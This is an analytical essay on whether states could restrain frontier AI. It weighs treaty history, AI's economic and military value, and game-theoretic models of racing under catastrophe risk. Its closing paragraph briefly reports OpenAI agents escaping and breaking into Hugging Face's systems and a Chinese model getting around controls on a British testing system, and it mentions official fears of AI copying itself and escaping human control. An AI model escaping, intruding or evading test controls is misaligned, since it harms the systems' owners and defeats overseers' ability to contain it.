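Feasibility can matter even when governments sincerely want restraint. Early in the twentieth century, states agreed to limit how submarines could attack merchant ships. A submarine that surfaced to give warning lost its main protection, and restraint broke down once crews tried to follow the rules in war. But cost could equally explain this failure, since obeying the rules meant giving up most of what made a submarine useful. The criteria overlap, and Scharre and Lamberth don't weight them. With so many criteria, an analyst can usually find one that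 fits a treaty after its fate is known. A stronger test would score agreements now and see which ones break.

### Few parties and old habits

Having few parties does not seem to explain why some agreements lasted. The ABM Treaty had only two parties and the Washington Naval Treaty had five, yet both ended after one country gave notice, while the landmine ban survived the loss of five members. An agreement with fewer parties is easier to reach and check, but each party is harder to replace.

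Promises might instead grow stronger with age, as officials get used to them and the forbidden activity comes to seem shameful. The United States offers some evidence of this, even though it never joined the landmine ban. Abramson reports that it produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave none to other countries until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But decades of restraint didn't make the practice secure. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use the mines more freely.

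The treaties that countries left were also old. The landmine ban had been in force for 26 years when Estonia gave notice, the ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, and the whaling ban was 33 years old when Japan left.

Statistics could easily overstate how much age protects a treaty. Suppose states sign 50 low-cost treaties and 50 high-cost ones. Each year, a low-cost treaty has a 1 per cent chance of breaking and a high-cost one has a 10 per cent chance, and these chances never change. At first, 5.5 per cent of the treaties break each year. After thirty years, about 37 low-cost treaties and two high-cost ones remain, and the yearly rate has fallen to about 1.5 per cent. The rate has fallen because most of the high-cost treaties have broken, even though no individual treaty has become safer. To show that norms strengthen with age, researchers have to compare treaties that cost about the same.

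### What 128 agreements can't settle

A large dataset should be more convincing than a few famous cases. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks what states do. At the two middle levels, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level, no oversight at all, is the largest group, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, or about 50.

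They also found that states made 17 new agreements with independent checks in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a fragile political choice. But they don't measure what each party gave up, so their figures can't show whether oversight or low cost makes agreements last. Some of the 50 agreements may have no inspectors because nobody wanted the forbidden weapon enough to cheat, and others because the parties wanted it badly and refused to let inspectors in, but the dataset groups them together.

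Comparing how long agreements lasted wouldn't alone separate the effect of low cost from the effect of oversight. Suppose that 80 per cent of low-cost agreements last without oversight, while 40 per cent of costly ones last without it and 60 per cent last with it. If states add oversight only to the costly agreements, 60 per cent of agreements with oversight will last, compared with 80 per cent of those without it, and oversight will look harmful although it helps. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to estimate the forgone value of each agreement when it was signed and again as circumstances changed. That would mean going through budgets and military plans for 128 agreements, many of them involving countries that keep such records secret.

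### Twelve restraints compared

Sorting twelve restraints by what the parties seem to have given up and by whether they kept their promises settles little, because twelve cases are too few.

| | Seemed cheap | Seemed costly |
|---|---|---|
| Lasted | Antarctic Treaty; ban on Antarctic mining; ban on nuclear weapons in orbit; end of CFCs | Britain's ban on its own slave trade; American allies' decision not to build nuclear weapons; Italy's closure of its nuclear power plants |
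| Broke | Biological Weapons Convention (Soviet Union); whaling ban (Japan) | Washington Naval Treaty; ABM Treaty; landmine ban (five neighbours of Russia) |

Four of the six low-cost restraints lasted, and so did three of the six costly ones. If cost made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the low-cost ones would still arise by chance half the time. The table disproves the simple rules that low-cost promises always last and that costly ones always break, but it can't show whether cost matters at all. The departures from the landmine ban are better evidence that it does, because every party had made the same promise and those that left were among the few for which mines had become more valuable.

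The result also depends on a few debatable labels. The allies' restraint could count as low-cost because American protection was a substitute for nuclear weapons. Soviet spending on germ weapons suggests that the Soviet Union's promise was costly. With those two changes, five of the six low-cost restraints lasted and only two of the six costly ones did, a gap that chance would produce about one time in eight. If the only change to the original labels is instead to count CFCs as costly, because nobody in 1987 knew whether industry could do without them, then three of five low-cost restraints lasted and four of seven costly ones did, which is almost no difference.

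Hindsight probably biases the labels in the sceptic's favour, because people tend to call a treaty low-cost if it survived and high-cost if it didn't. One remedy would be to have historians who don't know whether a treaty lasted rate its cost using only documents from before it was signed, but there are few such historians.

The choice of cases distorts the comparison in more than one direction. A random sample of treaties would contain many agreements that nobody has wanted to break, which would make low-cost promises look much more durable. The table also leaves out deals that governments refused, such as the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States did not ratify. The costly promises that states did make may have had unusual support, such as American protection or Britain's religious voters. If so, the table makes costly restraint look easier than it would be for a typical country.

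Even whether an agreement "lasted" or "broke" depends on when someone looks. In 2000 the ABM Treaty would have counted as a success. It was in force for longer than the ban on Antarctic mining has been so far.

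## How much would be given up by restraining frontier AI?

States that agreed to restrain frontier AI would mostly give up benefits they don't have yet. AI companies already earn large sums, but AI has so far done little to raise national output, and the largest predicted gains would come from systems that nobody has built. Governments use such predictions to decide whether to sign an agreement, as they did with undiscovered Antarctic oil. The gross value of AI is what a state expects to gain from it before subtracting any harm, including the risk of catastrophe.

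### What AI yields now

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That is nearly three times as much as two years earlier, and Chang (2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*) attributes it to building AI infrastructure. Furman (2026, *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*) estimates that American investment in data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of output. This is a larger share than in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s.

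The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.4 per cent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to AI building, software investment and consumer spending. But the United States imports most of its AI equipment. An imported $100,000 server adds $100,000 to investment, but the same amount is subtracted as an import, so the purchase itself adds nothing to American output.

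Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the size of the economy without the AI boom. Spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of output, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, so the building boom had raised output by only about 0.3 per cent in total. Including the extra spending encouraged by rising share prices brought the effect to about 0.6 per cent. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) similarly finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo gives a much higher figure in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). His figure is hard to reconcile with the other two unless it leaves out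 imports.

Even the lower figures are a poor guide to the value that restraint would give up, because construction is a cost of AI, not a benefit. If companies stopped building data centres, many of the electricians and much of the money would go to other projects. Some of this displacement is already visible in private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres, which fell from 16.8 per cent of output in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. A data centre's lasting value depends on what people can do with it once it is running.

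That should eventually show up in productivity, or output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity in American non-farm businesses grew by 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter, revised from the Bureau's earlier figure of 2.1 per cent. The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent. Comparing the 2.4 per cent with the economy's 4.3 per cent growth rate exaggerates the gap, because the first figure covers a year and the second a single quarter. In that quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

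In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues think AI has had little effect on productivity so far. They find that productivity growth picked up mostly before generative AI came into use, and that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

Sales have grown much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August (You and Bye, *An update on AI’s most important number*, 2026). These figures are run rates, which project recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's had reached about $81 billion by the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion, or $70 billion if it counted sales through partners as Anthropic does (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion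 less than previously reported*, 2026). On Anthropic's method, the two add up to about $150 billion a year, or 0.45 per cent of American output, though many of their customers are abroad.

Revenue can understate the value of AI, because customers may gain much more than they pay and many people use it for free. It can also overstate that value, because some of the money would otherwise have bought other software or labour that did nearly the same job. Revenue also isn't profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion on that $16.3 billion.

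### What investors and economists expect

Investors in Anthropic and OpenAI are paying for much larger earnings than the companies have today. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, values Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. An investor who wants a 10 per cent annual return would pay that combined price for profits of $245 billion a year for ever, well above the two companies' combined revenue now. Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

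These sums show that investors and companies expect a lot from AI, but they don't measure what a country would gain. A company may invest $100 billion mainly to take customers from a rival. That can be worthwhile for the company even if the country gains little, and both companies might be glad to avoid the spending.

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on a country's output vary enormously. Daron Acemoglu's is among the lowest. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes it, Acemoglu combines the share of tasks that AI can affect with the amount it saves on them. For instance, if some tasks account for 5 per cent of the economy's costs and AI makes them a fifth cheaper, output rises by about 1 per cent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the midpoint of Acemoglu's estimates at 1.25 per cent of extra output in total after ten years. The key assumption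 is that AI mostly makes existing work cheaper, so the method gives little weight to anything AI might invent.

Other economists expect AI to do far more but still predict limited growth, because some essential tasks will improve slowly. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks "weak links". Suppose a job takes 50 hours at a computer and 50 hours on a building site. If AI does all the computer work instantly, the job still takes 50 hours. Output per worker doubles, but better software can't raise it further. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical work will be the weak link.

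In the past, a country that kept adding machines eventually ran short of people to work with them. Forecasts of explosive economic growth assume that this limit will disappear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that it would if AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled human labour, because machines could then build and run more machines. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade.

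Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can speed up its own development. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this can continue only if each doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubles the supply of automated research labour. Otherwise each round of progress adds less research labour than the next round needs, and progress slows. AI must also keep learning to do more of the research, or the work left to humans will limit the pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that shortages of data, or of computing power for experiments, could also slow progress. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a model in which growth can keep accelerating despite such bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

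A country could lose a great deal by restraining AI even if AI would raise growth only modestly. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 per cent a year to 3. After ten years, output would be 1.344 times its starting level (1.03¹⁰) instead of 1.219 times (1.02¹⁰), a difference of about 10 per cent. For the United States, whose output is now about $34 trillion a year, the difference would be about $4.2 trillion in the tenth year and $21 trillion over the decade.

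Acemoglu's forecast implies a gain about one-eighth as large by the tenth year. At the other extreme, an economy that somehow grew by 30 per cent a year for ten years would be more than eleven times as large as one that grew by 2 per cent a year.

The weak productivity figures don't rule out the higher forecasts. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on earlier general-purpose technologies, which often required firms to spend years reorganising before any gain appeared in the statistics. The figures are also consistent with AI never raising productivity much. Carollo and colleagues found only small effects so far, but they think AI is likely to have "large and persistent productivity effects". Their views are not the Federal Reserve's, but if finance ministry officials hold similar ones, their governments would see a strict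 limit on AI as expensive.

### Military and intelligence value

AI could help governments break into one another's computers. BlueDot Impact describes two attempts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons: Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007 and a cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment programme, reported in 2011. A cyberattack can achieve some of the same aims as an air strike without sending aircraft across a border, and it is easier to deny. One of the main obstacles is finding flaws in the target's software, which Parekh notes AI models can now do faster than people.

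Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and repair flaws first. If every country held back equally, each would lose some ability to attack but would also face weaker attacks. Countries could therefore give up fairly little in cyber operations by restraining AI, even if the temptation to defect is large, as with battleships in the 1920s. A state that kept the strongest models for itself would have better attacks and defences than everyone else.

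Codebreaking is a more recent example. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that the two companies' unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect newer American standards. If an intelligence agency had found such weaknesses first, it could have kept them secret and looked for ways to use them against other governments.

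That kind of advantage is valuable but may not last, because rivals can switch to stronger cryptography once they learn of the weakness. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. An agency might still be able to read old messages it had stored before its rivals switched.

Some people expect a lead in AI to be worth far more than a series of such advantages. They argue that the leading country could use its AI to build better AI, pull further ahead, and then develop weapons and defences that no rival could match. The leader could pull further ahead in capability even if its lead in months stayed the same. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a country six months ahead has models √3, or about 1.7, times as efficient as its rival's. If AI speeds up research until efficiency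 grows thirtyfold a year, the same six-month lead makes them √30, or about 5.5, times as efficient.

The history of nuclear weapons gives reason to doubt that such a lead would last or settle much. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945, and a large advantage in numbers and technology through the 1950s. It tried to protect its lead with secrecy, but Soviet spies had already learned a lot, and the attack on Hiroshima had revealed that a bomb was possible. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that much of the advantage was gone by the early 1960s. AI may be even harder to keep secret because it is digital, companies develop most of it, and anyone who uses a new model can see what has become possible.

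Nuclear weapons also limit what a lead in AI could achieve. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can destroy its enemy's cities even if the enemy has much better software. To escape that threat, the country leading in AI would have to find the submarines, disable the missiles or shoot down almost all of them. Better AI might help with each, but the country would still need sensors and interceptors, which take time to build and test. Rivals would probably see some of the construction and respond.

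Believers in a decisive lead can reply that AI, unlike atomic bombs, helps design better versions of itself, and that robots would make it faster to build things. So the military argument depends on much the same question as the economic one, which is whether slow physical work and scarce computing power would hold back a country with very capable AI. Nobody has shown that a decisive lead is impossible, and a government might act on even a small chance of one.

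### Who gets the benefits

A large country that cooled the planet would get only a small share of the benefit, about $10 billion a year by AI Impacts' estimate, because it couldn't charge other countries for the rest. Owners of nuclear power plants can't charge for cleaner air either, but they can at least sell electricity.

An AI company can keep its model on its own computers, charge for each use and refuse to serve anyone who doesn't pay. A government can use the model in its own armed forces and deny it to rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government about the cryptographic weaknesses before they told anyone else. Korzekwa also expected AI's value to be easier to capture, but wasn't sure in 2023 that AI would differ from drug development in this respect. Annual funding for AI was then around $100 billion. Four companies now invest about seven times as much, which suggests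 they expect to keep a good part of what AI earns.

Competition will limit how much of the gains from AI American developers keep. Rivals can copy their methods and cut prices, and models that anyone may download, many of them Chinese, are improving quickly. But in March 2026, fewer than 6 per cent of American consumers who used AI used these models. The American AI boom also benefits foreign companies that make chips and servers.

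Competition reduces a company's gain more than its country's. When competition lowers prices, the company loses revenue, but its customers gain, and many of them live and pay taxes in the same country. A government weighing an agreement would count the gains of its companies, consumers and armed forces together.

The value of the newest systems is also concentrated in a few companies and countries. A handful of companies dominate training in the United States, and their strongest foreign competitors are Chinese. Most other countries couldn't build a frontier system soon. Under an agreement, they might lose access to better products, but the United States and China would give up most of the military and commercial advantage. Those two countries would therefore have the most reason to refuse or to cheat.

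### When nobody can punish the cheat

If a country broke the agreement and gained a permanent lead, it would be too strong to punish by the time its rivals responded, like a faction that seizes the government in a civil war.

The repeated game can include this possibility. As before, R, T and P are a state's payoffs per period from mutual restraint, from cheating alone and after the agreement collapses, d is the discount factor, and the others respond after k periods. Let q be the probability that the cheat gains a permanent lead before they do, and so receives T for ever. Keeping the promise is then at least as good as cheating when

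(1 − q) × dᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

Suppose the others respond to cheating after one period, with R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.95 as in the earlier example. Let q be the chance that cheating brings a permanent lead. A promise that means giving up a lot (T = 20) fails once q exceeds about 6 per cent, while one that means giving up little (T = 4) fails only once q exceeds about 65 per cent. If a permanent lead is certain, no threat of punishment can sustain either promise, because the cheat would never be punished.

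These payoffs are invented, but they show why a government that thinks a decisive lead is unlikely might still be tempted to cheat. Harsher penalties help as long as the lead isn't certain. If q is 50 per cent, the costly promise still holds when sanctions lower a caught cheat's payoff by about 17 per period. That is over five times what the state gets from keeping its promise, so other countries might not be willing or able to impose such a large penalty.

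The calculation also leaves out the fear that a rival will win a permanent lead. A state that expects to obey the agreement might still start a secret programme as insurance, even if it would prefer that nobody had one. If its rival reasons the same way, the agreement can fail even though both governments wanted it to work.

Other states could instead try to stop the cheating state before it succeeds. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. In the model, sabotage lowers q, while sanctions lower P. Sabotage could deter cheating even if the cheater couldn't be punished afterward, but rivals would have to notice the attempt in time and be able to disrupt it.

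Rivals would find it difficult to recognise an attempt to gain a decisive lead. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has a test for dangerous AI as reliable as the neutron measurements that identified banned missiles under the INF Treaty. A rival might wait too long for proof, or attack an ordinary commercial data centre on suspicion. If gaining a decisive lead took many years and visible construction, rivals would have more time to detect the attempt, and ordinary penalties would be more likely to work.

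### AI beside earlier restraints

Most figures in the table are rough, and they compare different things. The AI figures assume that a country gives up AI's whole economic effect, so they are upper limits for an agreement that allows some progress. Percentages are shares of the country's output in one year unless otherwise noted.

| Activity given up | Gross forgone value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in orbit (Soviet Union, 1963) | About 0% of military spending | Guess, based on American intelligence that missiles were cheaper and better |
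| Antarctic minerals (US, 1991) | 0.01% or less, once | Guess, from an imagined $10 billion profit in 2048 |
| CFCs (US, 1992) | 0.03% a year | Forecast from the time |
| Geoengineering (one large country, 2023) | 0.04% a year | Guess, using American output |
| Nuclear power instead of coal (US, 2023) | 0.06% a year | Later estimate, leaving out health and climate |
| Slave trade and related business (Britain, 1808–67) | 1.78% a year | Later estimate, partly a guess |
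| AI: revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) | 0.45% a year | Company figures, not a measure of net gain |
| AI: Acemoglu's forecast | 1.25% in the tenth year | Forecast |
| AI: growth of 3% instead of 2% | 10% in the tenth year | Guess |
| AI: growth of 30% instead of 2% | Over 1,000% in the tenth year | Guess |
| AI: military advantage | Unknown | No usable estimate |

If Acemoglu's forecast is right, giving up AI would cost a country less per year than Britain seems to have paid annually for sixty years, but far more than the United States expected to pay for giving up CFCs. If AI would instead add one percentage point to annual growth, the yearly cost would exceed Britain's in the second year and keep rising. The United States and China also couldn't be as confident as Britain was that a rival wouldn't defeat them by doing what the agreement forbids.

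## Does the danger of frontier AI cancel the value of what would be given up?

A government gives up very little by refusing to build something that would probably destroy it. This is the strongest objection to counting restraint on AI as costly. It applies even to forecasts that AI would raise growth to 30 per cent a year, because those forecasts leave out the chance that an AI system kills everyone, including its owners.

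Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think everyone would almost certainly die if anyone built an AI much smarter than humans with methods like today's. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they argue that any government that understood the danger would want a treaty and help enforce it. Even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, hasn't used them, because its leaders don't want to die.

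Katja Grace of AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that catastrophe is nearly certain. Writing in Time, she imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person starts to sprint for fear that someone clumsier will. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) adds that people can race without a good reason. For example, cities might compete to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses held treasure or soldiers.

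### Subtracting the danger

American officials could estimate the net forgone value for CFCs, which is the forgone value minus the expected harm. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, but an invented example can show how the danger affects net forgone value.

Suppose a state gets 3 if everyone holds back and 100 if it alone builds powerful AI and keeps control of it. A catastrophe costs it L, and the probability of catastrophe is p. Racing alone is then worth

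100 × (1 − p) − p × L,

which is less than 3 when

p > 97 ÷ (100 + L).

If a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good (L = 100), the state should hold back only if p is above about 49 per cent. If it would be ten times as bad (L = 1,000), the threshold falls to about 9 per cent.

The net forgone value in this example is 97 − p × (100 + L). If L is 1,000, this is 42 at a 5 per cent risk and −123 at a 20 per cent risk. Two governments that agree on AI's benefits but estimate the risk differently can therefore disagree about whether restraint means giving up any value on balance.

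Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some government might take the gamble if it thought AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. At those odds, holding back is better in the example only if L is above 1,840. They think the real odds are far worse.

A larger prize doesn't necessarily make racing more attractive. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that people who want the United States to race assume the winner's AI could overpower a nuclear-armed superpower. An AI that strong would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If the prize in the example rises from 100 to 1,000 and L rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the threshold stays at about 9 per cent.

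### If the rival races anyway

So far, we have assumed that the state could prevent the catastrophe by holding back. It can't if a rival is going to build the same AI. Suppose that losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 0, and that L is 1,000. Suppose also that if both states race, each is equally likely to win, and their haste adds two percentage points to the risk.

| | Payoff if one racer creates a 5% risk | Payoff if one racer creates a 20% risk |
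|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 45 | −120 |
| Only the rival races | −50 | −200 |
| Both race | −23.5 | −181 |

If the risk is 5 per cent, the state does better by racing whether or not its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and so is the choice of whether to cheat on a treaty that requires giving up something valuable. If the risk is 20 per cent, the state's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each side is willing to hold back if it can be sure that the other will.

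In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty needs a threat of punishment. In an assurance problem, a state doesn't want to cheat if its rival is holding back, so the treaty mainly has to let each side see what the other is doing.

Grace gives an example with a 50 per cent chance of doom if anyone builds the AI. If both players hold back, each gets 0, and a player who builds alone gets −1. But if one builds, the other gets −6 by building too and −10 by holding back. If doom is much less likely, the game becomes an ordinary arms race. If it is nearly certain, nobody should build, even if others do.

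In the table's example, once the risk exceeds about 58 per cent, holding back is better even if the rival races. The United States was in a similar position with CFCs, since it estimated that it would gain by giving them up even if no other country did. A government would have to be very pessimistic about AI to reach the same conclusion.

Katzke and Futerman think AI is an assurance problem, and that inspections therefore don't have to be perfect. The example supports them if the danger is large. At a risk of 20 per cent, the state should hold back unless it thinks there is more than an 87 per cent chance that its rival is racing, but at 10 per cent it should race once it puts that chance above 35 per cent. A government that only just prefers restraint will need much better evidence that its rival is keeping the agreement.

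Tan (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe won't deter anyone. If the rival will build AI regardless, and a second racer adds nothing to the risk, the state faces the same expected loss whether it races or not. So at 20 per cent in the example, racing is better than holding back by 40, whether L is 1,000 or 1 million.

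In this example, though, the result no longer holds if a second racer makes a catastrophe even slightly more likely. With L at 1,000, the state should hold back if its own racing would add about four percentage points to the risk. With L at 1 million, 0.004 of a percentage point is enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes a rival more likely to race. A government that races because it assumes its rival will race regardless may therefore be helping to cause the rival's race.

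*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race to build AI or pause to maximise safety. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what building the AI requires, the paper's formulas imply that each state will pause if its rival does, as long as a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If it would be at least about nine times as bad, each state will pause even while its rival races. Many people would consider human extinction to be much more than nine times as bad as winning would be good.

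But pausing is unusually attractive in this model, because a state that pauses can still win. With the same figures, it has an 18 per cent chance of beating a rival that races. Under a real ban on building such systems, it could win only by breaking the ban.

Instead of racing or waiting, a state can also do safety research that its rival can use. In one of Grace's models, the rival puts all its effort into speed, unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and half the value of one side's safety research carries over to the other. The state does best by putting all its effort into safety and giving up any chance of winning, because this makes the rival's AI much less dangerous. The result depends on the rival using the research, and a government might refuse to if it distrusted the source.

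### What governments say about the danger

These calculations depend on what leaders believe, right or wrong. Karl Mueller makes this point about the fear of attack in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Even if AI could never make a disarming first strike possible, a government that feared one might attack first. Similarly, a real danger that leaders don't believe in won't reduce what they think they are giving up.

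President Trump doesn't appear to believe in the danger. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reports that he rejected such concerns in September and said his priority was to stay ahead of China. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes him telling reporters on 13 September that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". He said the government could "put guardrails" on AI but gave no details, and added that "whoever wins AI wins". He has also kept supporting new data centres while politicians in both parties distance themselves from them.

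A president who thinks catastrophe won't happen subtracts nothing from the 97 in the example. His remarks were partly a message to voters and China, so they may not match what he hears from advisers. But they give China little reason to expect American restraint, and in an assurance problem China's expectation matters as much as his private opinion.

Chinese authorities have taken the danger more seriously on paper. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a safety framework from September 2024 in which officials accepted that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 regulators told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance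 challenges* (2026) reports that in July President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control" and, in the same speech, praised its "great opportunities".

These documents are better evidence of concern than a speech, because Chinese companies have to take account of them. But they ask developers to keep AI under control, not to stop making it stronger. A government can consistently worry about the danger and still let developers build stronger AI if it thinks good engineering can make the risk small.

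Some of China's fear is also about American AI. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. This kind of danger gives a government more reason to race, because it makes falling behind worse. Only the fear of losing control of its own AI lowers the net value of building it. A government that calls AI dangerous may therefore want to stop or to catch up.

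The two fears came together in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the leading companies to slow down. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). A state-backed newspaper called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). But Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The Chinese reaction therefore shows that Beijing disliked a slowdown that would preserve an American lead, but it is little evidence of how Beijing would respond to equal limits on both sides.

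The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX publicly agreed with Amodei. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) replied that their companies were still expanding their computing power and releasing new models, and concluded that the executives wanted to protect their dominance. The same behaviour also fits an assurance problem, in which each company would slow down if the others did, so the executives' statements and their companies' spending can't show which explanation is right.

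### Experts and voters

Many AI researchers estimate that the risk is close to the level at which the decision would change. Grace describes in Time a 2022 survey of more than 550 researchers, in which nearly half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues cite a later survey of over 2,700, in which 38–51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes that bad. They add that the median forecast for extinction is often around 5 per cent.

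With L at 1,000, a leader who accepted the 5 per cent figure would race alone and one who accepted 10 per cent would not. A government therefore can't use the surveys to determine whether the risk is above or below the level at which it would race alone. The survey questions also cover the effects of AI in general, whereas a government has to estimate how much risk its own next few years of development would add. Researchers who build AI have no record of predicting events like these, because none has happened.

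In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, which Roussel and colleagues cite, 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, but someone can think so and still consider extinction very unlikely. Fewer express concern when asked about extinction. In an undated YouGov survey, 41 per cent were concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Most of them, 25 per cent of all respondents, did not name AI as one of their two most important issues, which leaves only about 2 per cent who did.

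British politicians supported the expensive campaign against the slave trade to win the votes of Dissenters, who made up about a fifth of the electorate. At least as large a share of Americans expect AI to cause human extinction, but few of them yet seem likely to choose a candidate because of it. A serious accident could change that quickly.

### The most optimistic builder

Even if most governments came to fear frontier AI, the one that feared it least could still build it. Suppose five governments are able to build it, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of badly underestimating the danger. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With only two such governments, the chance is 19 per cent. Agreement among experts reduces this problem only if every government able to build the AI listens to the experts.

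Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the frightened governments could restrain even a leader who thought AI was safe. If the United States, China, Russia and several others all believed their survival was at stake, they could threaten to use force against anyone who went ahead. This might work against a small country, but the threat is much less convincing against the United States or China, because attacking either would risk a nuclear war.

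The people who decide may also have less to lose than their country, or more to gain. Grace notes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, though it matters a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame or money. Roussel and colleagues point to the American election cycle, which rewards presidents for results within four years. A leader who expects the benefits of AI before the next election and the danger a decade later may discount a catastrophe that, for the country, would outweigh all those benefits.

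### A danger that nobody can measure

Governments could watch the ozone layer getting thinner, but they have no similar measurement of how close AI is to causing a catastrophe. Lawfare calls the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to give AI the aims its makers intend, whether an AI with other aims could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is also no reliable test for dangerous AI.

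This makes it easier for a government to believe whatever suits it. American officials could put a dollar value on the skin cancers that CFCs would cause, and other governments could check the science behind it. With AI, a government that wants to race can choose a low estimate of p, and nobody can prove it wrong.

The contrast with ozone is weaker than it looks, though, because governments agreed to the first CFC cuts before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole. Evidence of danger from AI has also begun to appear. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and in August a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got around the controls on a British government testing system.

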